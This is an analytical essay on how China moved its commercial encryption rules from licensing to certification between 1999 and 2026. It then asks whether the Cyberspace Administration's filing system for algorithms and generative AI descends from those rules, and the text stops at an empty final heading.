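# China's licensing of commercial cryptography and its filing system for AI models

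## The 1999 encryption rules and the retreat of March 2000

China has regulated commercial encryption since 1999, and since 2022 it has required providers of certain algorithms and artificial intelligence services to file them with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The encryption system began as a set of permissions for manufacture, sale, import and use. Between 2000 and 2023 the government replaced most of these with product testing, certification and trade controls. Both systems require a company to give a regulator details of its technology, so the encryption rules may have been a forerunner of the AI rules. Testing that hypothesis takes a fairly exact account of what the encryption rules required, who complied, and how much the government kept after foreign companies objected.

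Encryption makes data unreadable using a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a string of binary digits. Anyone with the right key can reverse the process, but an attacker who lacks it has to find a flaw or try keys one after another. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Related techniques provide authentication, which proves that a message or user is genuine.

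Governments want encryption for their own communications and for their banks, but their police and intelligence services also want to read other people's messages. A government that buys encryption from abroad also worries that the supplier has left a "back door", a hidden way in. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2019) describes an American and European debate centred on privacy and police access. It argues that the historical drivers in China have been economic development, technological autonomy and national security.

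Chinese law sorts encryption by the information it protects. Core and common cryptography protect state secrets, and the National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) covers them in a separate chapter. The State Council's *商用密码管理条例* (2023), the commercial cryptography regulations now in force, define the commercial category as technology, products and services that encrypt or authenticate information that is not a state secret. This includes a bank's payment system and a private person's email program.

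Four regulatory terms also need defining. A licence is permission that a company must hold before beginning an activity. In a filing (*beian*), a company submits prescribed information to a regulator. In law this creates a record, but in practice the company may have to wait for the regulator to accept it. Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter entry in an official record. Certification is a finding by an accredited body that a product meets a standard. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, interprets the 2019 law as making certification voluntary for most encryption products but compulsory for listed types of network equipment and security products.

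Officials and journalists do not always observe these distinctions. In January 2000 English-language newspapers wrote of a "registration" of encryption users, but the procedure led to an application for permission to use the product, which makes it a licence as defined above.

### Order No. 273

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 273 on 7 October 1999, and the *People's Daily* printed it eight days later. The order put a new body, the State Encryption Management Commission, in charge of commercial encryption from research to export. The 2023 regulations revised this order under the same Chinese title, so the current text does not show the rules companies faced in 1999.

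Outsiders could not tell at the time who controlled the commission. Its director, Yang Lingjun, told the reporter Forney that it answered to the State Council and declined to say more (*Foreigners Must Disclose Internet Secrets to Beijing Soon*, 2000). The commission later became the State Cryptography Administration. Many writers call the regulator OSCCA, after its commercial office, the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration. Some also use that name for the 1999 body, although Laskai and Segal date the office to 2005.

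*People's Republic of China* (Koops, 2013), an entry in a survey of national encryption laws, summarises the approvals. Only manufacturers that the state had designated could make encryption products, and they also needed the commission's approval for each type and model, including the key length. Since key length largely determines how long it takes to try every key, this let the commission influence how strong Chinese commercial encryption could be. Import and export each required a licence.

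Sellers needed a licence too, as a list of the approvals that the State Council abolished in 2017 shows. The list, in *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, a compliance guide by Fu, Zhou and Tan, lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, includes approvals for manufacturers, for sellers and for foreigners using encryption in China. A State Cryptography Administration (2017) notice from the same round of changes deleted wording that had confined commercial encryption research to institutions chosen by the regulator.

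The order also restricted users to products that the commission had approved. They could not use foreign encryption or encryption they had written themselves, even for internal data such as payroll. Foreign organisations and individuals in China could apply to use encryption, while diplomatic missions and consulates did not need permission. Forney quotes the order as stating that "no organization or individual can sell foreign commercial encryption products".

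The scope of the rules was unclear. Karen Sutter of the US-China Business Council pointed out in The China Business Review (2000) that they set no threshold of key length or strength and made no exception for mass-market goods. Read literally, they covered web browsers, email programs, mobile phones and most of the routers and servers that the Chinese internet ran on.

An implementing notice of 10 November 1999 alarmed foreign companies more than the order had. According to CBS News' *China Cracks Down On Internet*, an Associated Press report, the notice required foreign companies that wanted to sell products containing encryption to submit their source code. If the commission found the software unacceptable, Chinese encryption would have to replace it. Sutter wrote more cautiously that the rules appeared to ban foreign products and gave the commission a right to inspect how companies used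 encryption, but that nobody yet knew how the commission would apply either provision.

### The registration of January 2000

Companies and individuals had until 31 January 2000 to tell the commission what encryption software they used and, according to the Associated Press, its serial numbers. A second form, the "Application for Use", was to follow on a date the commission had not announced. Forney, who obtained a copy, reported that this form required the names of employees who used encryption, their email addresses and telephone numbers, and the location of their computers.

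Almost nobody came to register on deadline day. A news report from that day, *Chinese Crypto Regs? 'Whatever'* (2000), describes a handful of people in the lobby of the commission's office in Beijing, where applicants had to deliver the forms by hand. One of them, from a Chinese maker of chip cards, had learned of the rules the previous Friday. Yang, who was giving out forms, told the reporter that people with ordinary desktop software had to register, at a time when China had about nine million internet users.

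NewsScan's *Companies Ignore China's Encryption Regulations* (2000), a digest of press coverage, reported that virtually every Chinese and foreign company in the country missed the deadline. The claim rests on reporters' impressions rather than a count, but no account from the time contradicts it. Officials said they would not extend the deadline, but they had not decided what to do about the companies that missed it.

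Daniel Lapres, a lawyer writing in the same issue of The China Business Review, recalled a precedent from the early 1980s, when the authorities tried to make foreign companies register their telephones and fax machines. Most companies ignored the requirement, and the government eventually repealed it.

### Windows 2000 and the clarification

Microsoft planned to launch Windows 2000 in China on 20 March 2000. The operating system contained foreign-designed 128-bit encryption, so it could not have been sold there if the commission had strictly enforced the ban on foreign products. Reuters reported on 8 March that Beijing had approved the product (relayed by Webster 2000 on the news site Linux Today). Microsoft did not have to alter the encryption, according to Directions on Microsoft's *In Brief* (2000).

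This decision covered only one product, left the rule in place, and implied that the next operating system would also need a decision. In the same week, however, the commission sent American business groups a four-point letter that took most consumer technology out of the rules. The letter was dated only "March 2000"; DIGITALEUROPE gives 13 March, the day newspapers reported it.

The main point of the letter was the order's scope, which the commission now said was limited to specialised hardware and software "for which encryption and decoding operations are core functions". It listed wireless telephones, Windows and browsers as examples of products the order did not cover. Coverage thus depended on what a product was for. Browsers were exempt because people buy them to look at web pages, even though they also encrypt customers' card numbers. The order still applied to a box that a bank installs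 to encrypt traffic between its network and the outside world.

The letter also ruled out key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of decryption keys so that the state can obtain them. It said foreign businesses "do not need to be worried about this point", as translated in *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade* (Forney, 2000). The letter did not settle whether companies still had to register the encryption they used and name the employees who used it.

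### What survived

The concession was a reversal for Microsoft or Cisco, as Forney's headline called it, but it changed much less in law. The State Council did not amend Order No. 273, and the concession rested on a letter from the regulator about how it read the order. Products whose main purpose was encryption still required designated manufacturers, approval of each model and import licences. Laskai and Segal make the same point, and report that in 2005 the regulator fined Hewlett-Packard for selling laptops that contained an unapproved security chip. Laptops were clearly exempt, so the regulator probably treated the chip as a separate component whose core function was encryption. If so, the exemption covered a device but not everything inside it.

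Sources disagree about how long the exemption lasted. Koops tentatively reads the letter as covering only products from before 2000, with later ones needing a licence. Companies behaved as if the exemption were permanent. Carnegie Endowment (2021) says the exception for products with encryption as a "secondary function" had allowed foreign software and technology to keep operating in China. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, commenting on a draft revision of the rules in 2020, said that industry had relied on the letter since 2000. Two decades of practice are better evidence than Koops's tentative reading. But companies had so little legal security that DIGITALEUROPE was still asking the regulator in 2020 to keep to the letter.

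### Why the government wrote the rules

One explanation is industrial policy. In 1999 Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Cisco dominated the Chinese market for information technology, and the government wanted domestic firms to have a larger share. Banning foreign encryption and requiring Chinese code in its place would have forced foreign vendors to take on Chinese partners. In *China's long game in techno-nationalism*, Ahmed and Weber compare the making of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law with three earlier episodes in Chinese technology policy, and conclude that economic concerns consistently outweighed the security claims in laws aimed at foreign companies. As Laskai and Segal report their argument, the 1999 order regulated encryption in commerce but not in government ministries, which suggests that security was not the drafters' main concern.

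That inference looks weak. An order on commercial encryption would omit the encryption of state secrets whatever its motive, because other rules cover it. Laskai and Segal themselves note that the military and the Party use separate systems and suppliers, about which very little is public. The order may omit ministries only because the Chinese authorities covered commercial encryption and state secrets in separate rules. Ahmed and Weber would have a stronger case if evidence showed that ministries remained free to buy foreign encryption after 1999. Lapres wrote in 2000 that the government relied heavily on imported encryption, but that reliance could equally have alarmed the authorities.

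The user forms are hard to explain as industrial policy. Officials trying to build up Chinese suppliers might want to know which foreign products companies use, but they have no obvious need for the telephone number of each employee who uses them. Those numbers would be useful for monitoring communications. Officials at the commission acknowledged to Forney that they worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Associated Press linked the rules to official fear of dissidents and of Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, whose followers had organised protests by email.

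Sutter reported that many people in China believed foreign encryption contained back doors. Jay Hu, who represented American technology firms in Beijing and had reason to complain of protectionism, said China tended to see the matter as "an information security issue, not a trade issue".

Sutter believed that commercial and security interests had converged, and that government agencies were also competing for control of the internet and for the income that regulating electronic commerce would bring. This seems the most plausible account, partly because it explains why the order was so broad. A ban on foreign products suited both the officials who wanted a domestic industry and those who feared back doors, so neither group had much reason to narrow it. The public record is not enough to determine how much weight each motive carried.

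### Why it gave way

Foreign pressure is the obvious explanation for the retreat. The US-China Business Council lobbied the commission. William Daley, the American commerce secretary, planned to raise the rules with Chinese officials at Davos in January, just after Washington had loosened its own limits on encryption exports, and Charlene Barshefsky, the trade representative, promised to raise them too. A public quarrel over Windows would have come at a bad time for China, which had reached agreement with the United States on joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in November 1999 but was still negotiating with the European Union and needed Congress to vote for permanent normal trade relations. The March letter cited WTO rules and promises to foreign governments as reasons for revising the regulations.

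China's pending accession to the WTO gave foreign governments bargaining power during a few months when China wanted their votes, but WTO law did not compel the change. China was not yet a member, and Lapres expected the Chinese authorities to interpret the treaty's national security exception broadly once it was.

The rules would also have been nearly impossible to enforce. The commission could not process nine million users who had to appear in person, and Hu doubted that Chinese companies could write the replacement encryption for a foreign web server. Strict enforcement would have delayed new mobile networks and the electronic commerce that other parts of the government were promoting. Laskai and Segal take the quick retreat as a sign that officials had never agreed on the order's purpose.

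Some of the retreat may have been routine. Before the letter appeared, Sutter wrote that China generally treated the first few months of a new rule as a comment period, during which officials drafted the detailed provisions, and that she expected the commission to do the same here. If she was right, the broad text of October 1999 was partly an opening position. But the commission had set a deadline, refused to extend it and told desktop users to register, which suggests it was doing more than gathering comments. Outside pressure probably determined the exemption's scope and timing, and the empty lobby on 31 January had already made some change likely.

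## From general licensing to testing and certification, 2000 to 2026

The clarification of March 2000 left the approval system in force for products whose core function was encryption. The regulator issued detailed rules on the sale of these products in December 2005. In March 2007 it added rules on their use, with a separate set for foreign organisations and individuals.

According to Inside Privacy (2017), a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, customers could use an approved domestic product without further permission. Foreign companies and individuals with a legitimate business need could also apply to use a foreign product, though hardware required an import permit as well. As of 2017, however, the regulator had never approved a foreign-invested company to make or sell commercial encryption.

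In 2005 the regulator fined Hewlett-Packard over a security chip in its laptops. The fine shows that the regulator was willing to act against a large foreign company, but a single case is little evidence of how often it did so.

The government also promoted Chinese ciphers. In 2003 it announced that wireless networking equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese alternative to the security built into Wi-Fi. Its cipher was secret and only a few Chinese companies had access to it, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them. The American government objected at cabinet level, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. A similar dispute arose over ZUC, a cipher for fourth-generation mobile networks. In 2012 American companies reported that officials planned to allow only Chinese ciphers on those networks, and in December China promised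 Washington that it would not mandate one.

ZUC and SM4, the renamed WAPI cipher, were published as Chinese industry standards in 2012 and national standards in 2016, according to the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). The International Organization for Standardization adopted ZUC in 2020 and SM4 in 2021.

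The regulator had more success with buyers it could control directly. China grades information systems from one to five by the harm their failure would cause, and the regulator required Chinese algorithms at level three or above. This gave Chinese ciphers a reliable market without requiring them in every phone and laptop.

### The repeals of 2017

On 29 September 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals for manufacturers and sellers of commercial encryption, and the permits that foreigners needed to use it. The regulator then repealed the 2005 rules on sales and both sets of 2007 rules on use in its Announcement No. 32, dated 1 December.

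Each product model still needed approval. Any company with legal personality and adequate technical capacity could now apply. It had to submit a technical report, a security design report and a user manual, and the regulator tested a sample. The product had to use an algorithm that the regulator recognised. Time spent on the security review did not count towards the official deadlines. Manufacturers also had to report their production and sales to the authorities every January.

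Inside Privacy described this as a shift from regulating companies to regulating products, which could make competition fairer for foreign manufacturers. That seems right, since a foreign manufacturer could now apply on the same terms as a Chinese one, but the condition on algorithms still favoured companies that used Chinese ciphers. Foreign software, including virtual private network (VPN) programs, which encrypt internet traffic, no longer needed approval. For imported hardware that still required a permit, the regulator planned to check more closely who would use it and for what.

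The State Council removed the approvals as part of a batch, and Announcement No. 32 cites a general campaign to cut red tape, so the repeals were not purely a decision about encryption. They probably did not conflict with the encryption regulator's own plans, however, because it had already published a draft law in April 2017 that took much the same approach.

### The Cryptography Law

The regulator was also the principal drafter of the Cryptography Law, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation. The legislature adopted the law on 26 October 2019, after two readings, and it took effect on 1 January 2020.

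Articles 6 to 8 divide cryptography into three classes, core, common and commercial. Core cryptography can protect information up to the "top secret" level and common cryptography up to "secret", and both are themselves state secrets. Commercial cryptography is not a state secret, and citizens and companies may use it "in accordance with law". Inside Privacy (2019) concluded that this wording seemed to remove most of the earlier restrictions on using foreign products.

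For most commercial products, the law replaced model-by-model approval with voluntary testing and certification (Article 25). Under Article 26, products that bear on national security, people's livelihood or the public interest go into a catalogue, and companies may sell listed products only after those products have passed testing and certification. A company that breaks this rule can have the products and its gains confiscated and be fined up to three times those gains. For a listed product, certification has much the same effect as a licence, although an accredited body makes the decision instead of the regulator.

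Article 27 covers critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm national security or the public. Where other rules require such a system to use commercial encryption, its operator must use it and assess whether it is secure. If the operator buys encryption products that may affect national security, the purchase must go through a review led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). These duties fall on the operator, but they also affect which suppliers it will consider.

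Two provisions address complaints foreign companies had made since 1999. Article 21 requires officials to treat foreign-invested companies equally and forbids officials to force the transfer of encryption technology. Article 31 forbids officials to demand source code or other proprietary information about encryption from companies or the bodies that test their products.

The ban on demanding source code binds government departments and their staff, but it does not expressly prevent a testing laboratory from asking a manufacturer for code. The laboratory must keep trade secrets confidential, and officials may not require it to pass the code on. These rules do little to reassure a company that distrusts the laboratory itself, and Inside Privacy listed the protection of technology during testing among the questions the law left open.

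### Import and export controls

Article 28 requires an import licence for commercial cryptography that can encrypt data and that concerns national security or the public interest. Exports need a licence if they concern national security, the public interest or China's international obligations. Cryptography in "mass consumption products" is exempt from both requirements.

The law did not define that phrase. Han Kun Law Offices' *Han Kun Newsletter Issue 165* (2021) reports that in April 2020 the regulator explained it as covering products that the public can buy through ordinary retail channels, for personal use, and whose encryption functions users cannot easily change. In March 2000 the regulator had asked whether encryption was a product's core function. The newer test depends on how a product is sold and whether users can easily change its encryption, so a messaging app could qualify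 even if encryption were its main selling point.

The commerce ministry, the encryption regulator and the customs administration issued the lists in November 2020 in Announcement No. 63, which took effect on 1 January 2021. Only four kinds of product need an import licence: encrypted telephones, encrypted fax machines, dedicated encryption machines (including plug-in cards) and VPN equipment. All four entries set a minimum key length, which is 64 bits for symmetric ciphers, where the same key encrypts and decrypts. Encryption machines and VPN equipment need a licence only if they also run at 10 gigabits per second or more.

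Modern symmetric ciphers normally use keys of 128 bits or more, so the key-length condition excludes almost nothing. Coverage of machines and VPN equipment therefore depends on the speed condition, which exempts the slower equipment that a small office would buy. The entry for telephones has no speed condition and, read literally, would cover an ordinary smartphone if there were no consumer exemption.

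The export list is longer and also covers security chips, key-management products, quantum encryption devices and equipment for breaking encryption, along with related software and technology, according to Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export* (2020). Han Kun Law Offices writes that a company exporting controlled items without a licence faces a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or five to ten times its illegal proceeds if these exceed 500,000 yuan.

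Global Trade Alert's *China cryptography products subject to same restrictions as military equipment* (2020), an entry in a trade policy database, counts the announcement as two harmful measures and no liberalising ones. This overstates the change, because China had controlled encryption imports and exports since 1999. The law firm Pillsbury points out that exporters had previously needed licences but had no detailed list of what was covered. The import list also replaced older catalogues. Companies can now check a specification against a published threshold, which is an improvement even if the trade barrier remains.

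### Compulsory encryption for important systems

In April 2023, the State Council revised the 1999 order to match the new law, by Order No. 760, and the revised regulations took effect on 1 July. They confirm the change from company licences to testing and certification, but the testing laboratories now need the encryption regulator's approval. Officials may enter business premises, question managers and copy contracts and accounts. If customs officers have evidence that a shipment may be on a control list, they can hold it until the commerce ministry and the encryption regulator decide whether it is.

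The regulations add most to the duties of critical infrastructure operators, who must use certified products and algorithms, protocols and key management methods that the regulator has reviewed. Operators of other networks must use encryption according to their system's grade. Mok (2023) noted in *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* that it remained unclear whether Chinese algorithms would be compulsory in some cases. The regulations let the regulator make them compulsory without naming any, by declining to approve the alternatives.

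A separate set of assessment rules, in force since November 2023, applies to every system that must by law use commercial encryption. The operator first writes an encryption plan and may not build from a plan that fails assessment. The finished system must then pass a second assessment, which compares it with the plan, before it goes into operation. After that, the operator must repeat the assessment at least once a year. A system that fails a repeat assessment can stay in operation during repairs if the operator takes steps to protect it.

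The operator may carry out these assessments itself if it has qualified staff and equipment, or hire an approved laboratory. Either way, it must file the report with the authorities within 30 days. Officials check the form of the filing and can send it back. The national regulator may also examine a sample of the results and order a new assessment. Legally, this is a filing (*beian*), but the system must also pass a substantive test.

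In June 2025 the regulator issued further rules for critical infrastructure jointly with the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules took effect on 1 August 2025. Operators must appoint qualified people to manage keys and audit the encryption, and must check the backgrounds of their encryption specialists. They must also report every January to the department that oversees their industry, which then reports to the three issuing bodies. The regulator also runs a national system for monitoring the security of encryption in critical infrastructure. One clause protects suppliers by barring inspectors from telling an operator to buy a particular brand.

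USITO's *SCA Released Administrative Measures for the Use of Cryptography* (2026) reports that measures in effect from 1 July 2026 kept a licensing regime for the use of encryption in electronic certification, the service that authenticates digital signatures. In August the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would bar carmakers from using proprietary algorithms that lack standard verification or regulatory approval, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026). Because cars are consumer goods, the standard would extend control over algorithms well beyond critical infrastructure.

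A draft standard of 20 November would set detailed technical requirements for how infrastructure operators meet their existing duties. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Beijing cyber police used the occasion to remind operators that encryption is mandatory.

### One device in 2001 and 2026

The March 2000 exemption did not cover foreign companies' VPN gateways, which encrypt all the traffic between a customer's offices, because their purpose is encryption.

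| | 2001 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Importing it | Licence from the encryption regulator | Licence from the commerce ministry at 10 gigabits per second or more; otherwise none |
| Selling it to a Chinese company | Prohibited | Allowed, after certification if the product is in the catalogue |
| Use by a foreign company in China | Permission from the regulator | No permission |
| Making it in China | State designation and approval of each model | No manufacturer licence; certification if the product is in the catalogue |
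| Source code | The regulator could demand it from foreign vendors | Officials may not demand it |
| Use in critical infrastructure | Foreign products prohibited | Certified product, reviewed algorithms and possibly a national security review |

An importer of a fast gateway applies through the provincial commerce department. The application includes identity documents for the importer's managers, the contract, a technical description of the encryption, and a certificate naming the final user and purpose. The ministry and the encryption regulator have 45 working days to decide. An importer of a slower model does not have to apply, and a private Chinese company could then buy the gateway much as it would buy other office equipment.

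A power company would be much harder to win as a customer, because the gateway would need certification and its algorithms would have to pass the regulator's review. A manufacturer that offered only foreign ciphers would be taking a considerable risk and would probably have to add Chinese ones. It would also face Chinese competitors that use these requirements as a selling point. In December 2026 the security company 盛邦安全 told investors that its 200-gigabit gateway had obtained commercial encryption certification and used domestic hardware and algorithms under Chinese control, according to 第一财经's *盛邦安全：200G高速链路加密网关已正式获得商用密码认证* (2026). The company would probably need a licence to export a gateway that fast.

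### How far this was a liberalisation

The word is accurate for ordinary commerce. A foreign company can now sell encryption that it could not legally sell in 2001, and its customers no longer need permission to use it. The change also has a firmer legal basis than the concession of March 2000, because it is in a statute rather than a letter from the regulator.

Order No. 273 restricted which encryption a company could use. Operators of critical infrastructure must now use encryption, have it assessed every year and report the results, and they can be fined up to 1 million yuan if they refuse to correct a failure. These duties may well make power grids and banks safer, and many governments impose security standards on such systems. But they also let the regulator keep much of the influence over algorithms and suppliers that it had under the old licences, in the part of the market where the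 Chinese government cares most about having it.

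## Filing of algorithms and AI models since 2022, and whether it descends from encryption licensing

The CAC began its filing system with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which stories, videos or products each user sees. Under rules in force since 1 March 2022, a provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means it can sway what many people think or bring them together to act. This test can cover very different services. Sheehan (2024) noted in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the first filings ranged from search-engine filters to apps that recommend parenting tips.

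Article 24 of the rules gives the provider ten working days from launch to submit its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Article 27 adds a security assessment. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, infers from the deadline that the drafters had a record in mind rather than a permission. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.)

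The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022, and they contained little detail. The social media company Weibo said its list of popular searches was based on the sum of a topic's search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". But the CAC collects more than it publishes. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines screenshots in the user manual for the filing website. Companies had to name their training datasets, say whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload their security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du concluded that officials did not appear to have access to the underlying code.

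Rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, extended the filing duty to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. They also cover companies that supply such technology to other businesses. The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Under Article 17, providers that meet the same test of public opinion and social mobilization must follow the 2022 filing procedure.

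### A chatbot's two filings

The written rules would therefore let a company launch a chatbot and file it up to ten working days later, but in practice the CAC has added a second, pre-launch filing for generative AI. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through both filings. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

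The company usually starts with the algorithm filing, which the lawyers described as largely a formality. The search company Baidu has two such entries for its Ernie model, one for the consumer app and website and one for the products it sells to businesses. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) assign each component of a product to one of the two filings. In their example, the search and ranking algorithms go through the algorithm filing and the generative part goes through the second filing. But Bit Wise found that the generative model normally goes through both.

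The company applies for the second filing through the CAC's provincial office. It attaches a security self-assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The self-assessment must document where the training data came from and how the company will respond when the model produces forbidden output. It runs to more than 100 pages, according to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026).

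The company also creates accounts that officials, or possibly contractors working for them, use to question the chatbot before the public can. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes repeatedly. The CAC has not published what its testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the questions to focus on political and other content controls. A draft standard from October 2023 gives some idea of the thresholds. Sheehan reports that it would have limited objectionable material to under 4 percent of each training dataset and required acceptable answers to over 90 percent of sensitive prompts. It would also have limited how many sensitive prompts a model could refuse, presumably so that a chatbot could not pass by declining to talk about politics.

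Once the CAC is satisfied, it publishes the service's name in a list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number to users. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to the public by September 2023, after what *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) calls "a filing application and approval". This was before the draft standard, when testing was still an informal exchange between companies and officials, so Baidu's experience may not match what the lawyers described in 2024. The lawyers also disagreed about whether provincial offices did their own testing or only forwarded documents to Beijing.

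A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model only has to register the application with a local CAC office, without substantive approval beforehand.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services was 190 in August 2024. It reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex, and 988 at the end of June 2026, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Filings rose from about 40 a month in the first half of 2026 to about 64 a month from July to October. Registrations rose faster, from about 27 a month to about 89, which means that much of the recent growth is in products that use a model that has already been filed.

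One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was thinking of reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head promised to simplify the process. The faster pace of filings in 2026 could mean quicker reviews or just more applicants, and outsiders cannot tell which because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

### Registration or licence

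Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, wrote that lawyers saw many AI firms merely registering their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that officials had begun treating filing "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they thought a model was safe enough.

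The interviews support Sheehan's account of public chatbots, since the lawyers agreed that officials test them before release and can keep them offline. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing quite well, and would also fit the lighter registration of applications. Part of the disagreement may arise because one word, *beian*, is used for procedures that differ greatly in strictness.

Later work tends toward the same view. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's system with Britain's register of algorithms used by government agencies. It classifies the Chinese system as "pre-market approval", whereas British agencies describe their own systems and no regulator reviews the entries. The paper relies on official documents and published entries, so it is better evidence of what the procedure requires than of how strictly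 officials apply it.

Sun goes further and calls filing a "survival condition", because an unfiled service risks fines, suspension and removal from app stores. That is right for a company that wants a mass audience in China, but Sun overstates the point by writing that the firms that have filed "are the only firms that exist". In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, and only about 45 percent had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public. Yin and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, write that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. Small services probably do operate without filing, at some risk.

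Apple's experience supports the licensing view. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported in July that Apple's AI features had been cleared, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners. *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (Ma, 2026) reported that in October the industry ministry updated the network access licence for one of Apple's phones, adding filing numbers for AI models to the record. The number for Apple's own model contains the digits 20250616, which look like a date. If Apple applied on 16 June 2025, it waited about thirteen months for the approval reported in July.

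For a public chatbot, then, the second filing works as a licence, but its legal label as a filing still matters to the company. An applicant for an encryption import licence can count on a decision by a fixed deadline. But an AI company may repeat testing and adjustment for a long time without receiving a formal refusal, so it probably has no decision to appeal.

### Testing the claim of descent

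In practice, AI filing looks much like the encryption approvals of 1999. But showing that it descends from them would require either the same institutions and laws behind both systems or evidence that the drafters of the AI rules borrowed from the encryption rules.

The two systems have different regulators. The State Cryptography Administration ran the encryption approvals under an order of the State Council and later under the 2019 law. The CAC, founded in 2014, drafted the algorithm rules and issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The State Cryptography Administration did not sign them. In 2025, three years after the algorithm registry began, it issued joint rules with the CAC on encryption in critical infrastructure.

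The most detailed published account of how officials wrote the algorithm rules, by Sheehan, does not mention encryption. Based partly on conversations with advisers to the drafters, it traces the earliest public call for an algorithm registry to Liu Deliang, a legal academic, in 2016. A student had died after undergoing a bogus treatment found through an advertisement on Baidu, and Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether the company had manipulated its search results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Encryption is also absent from Pi and colleagues' discussion of the administrative background of filing and from Sun's list of other Chinese industries with entry controls.

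No Chinese or foreign author appears to have argued in print that AI filing grew out of the cryptography rules. Most drafting takes place in private, so an official could have had those rules in mind without leaving a public record. The same is true of almost any earlier Chinese regulation, so this possibility is no particular reason to single out the cryptography rules.

That leaves the resemblance itself, which is easiest to judge by setting the 1999 rules beside the current treatment of a public chatbot.

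| | Commercial encryption, 1999 | Public generative AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | State Encryption Management Commission | CAC |
| Trigger | The product encrypts information that is not a state secret | The service can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Timing | Approval before manufacture, sale, import and use | After launch in the 2022 text; before launch in practice |
| What officials examine | Type, model and key length; source code from foreign vendors | Training data, blocked keywords and the model's answers |
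| Foreign companies | Foreign products banned; foreign organisations could apply to use encryption | No general ban; more cautious review of products that rely on foreign services |

The two systems are most alike in how they review products. In both, the company documents its own product and officials then test it. The encryption regulator asked manufacturers for reports and a sample of each product model, while the CAC asks for a self-assessment and a test account.

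The triggers have much less in common. The 1999 rules applied to encryption wherever companies used it, while the AI rules apply to services offered to the public. A model that a company uses only for internal work generally needs no filing, although industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some business products. Officials also look for different things, since a chatbot is tested largely on what it will write about political subjects, while a cipher's strength does not depend on political views.

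Foreign companies face some of the same disadvantages under both systems. Yin and colleagues write that the CAC is more cautious about products that depend on foreign software services or infrastructure, because these are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the required content controls. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, written by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, calls "local-first" the working principle for public AI services in China. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen also supports local industry with subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

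Apple got its own model through the filing system, alongside Alibaba's Qwen, and had extended the filing to iPads and Macs by November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026). The encryption regulator, by contrast, had not approved a single foreign-invested manufacturer or seller by 2017. Apple's first features are limited to translation, writing tools and image cleanup, and the AI-powered version of its assistant Siri has to wait.

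The two systems' histories also make borrowing less likely. While encryption control was moving away from licences, AI filing moved from notice after launch towards review before it. By 2021, when the CAC wrote its algorithm rules, encryption control relied mostly on voluntary certification, and the AI rules contain little like that. The CAC might have chosen a light filing system because it had learned from encryption that broad licensing was unworkable, but nobody involved has reported this.

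### Rival ancestors

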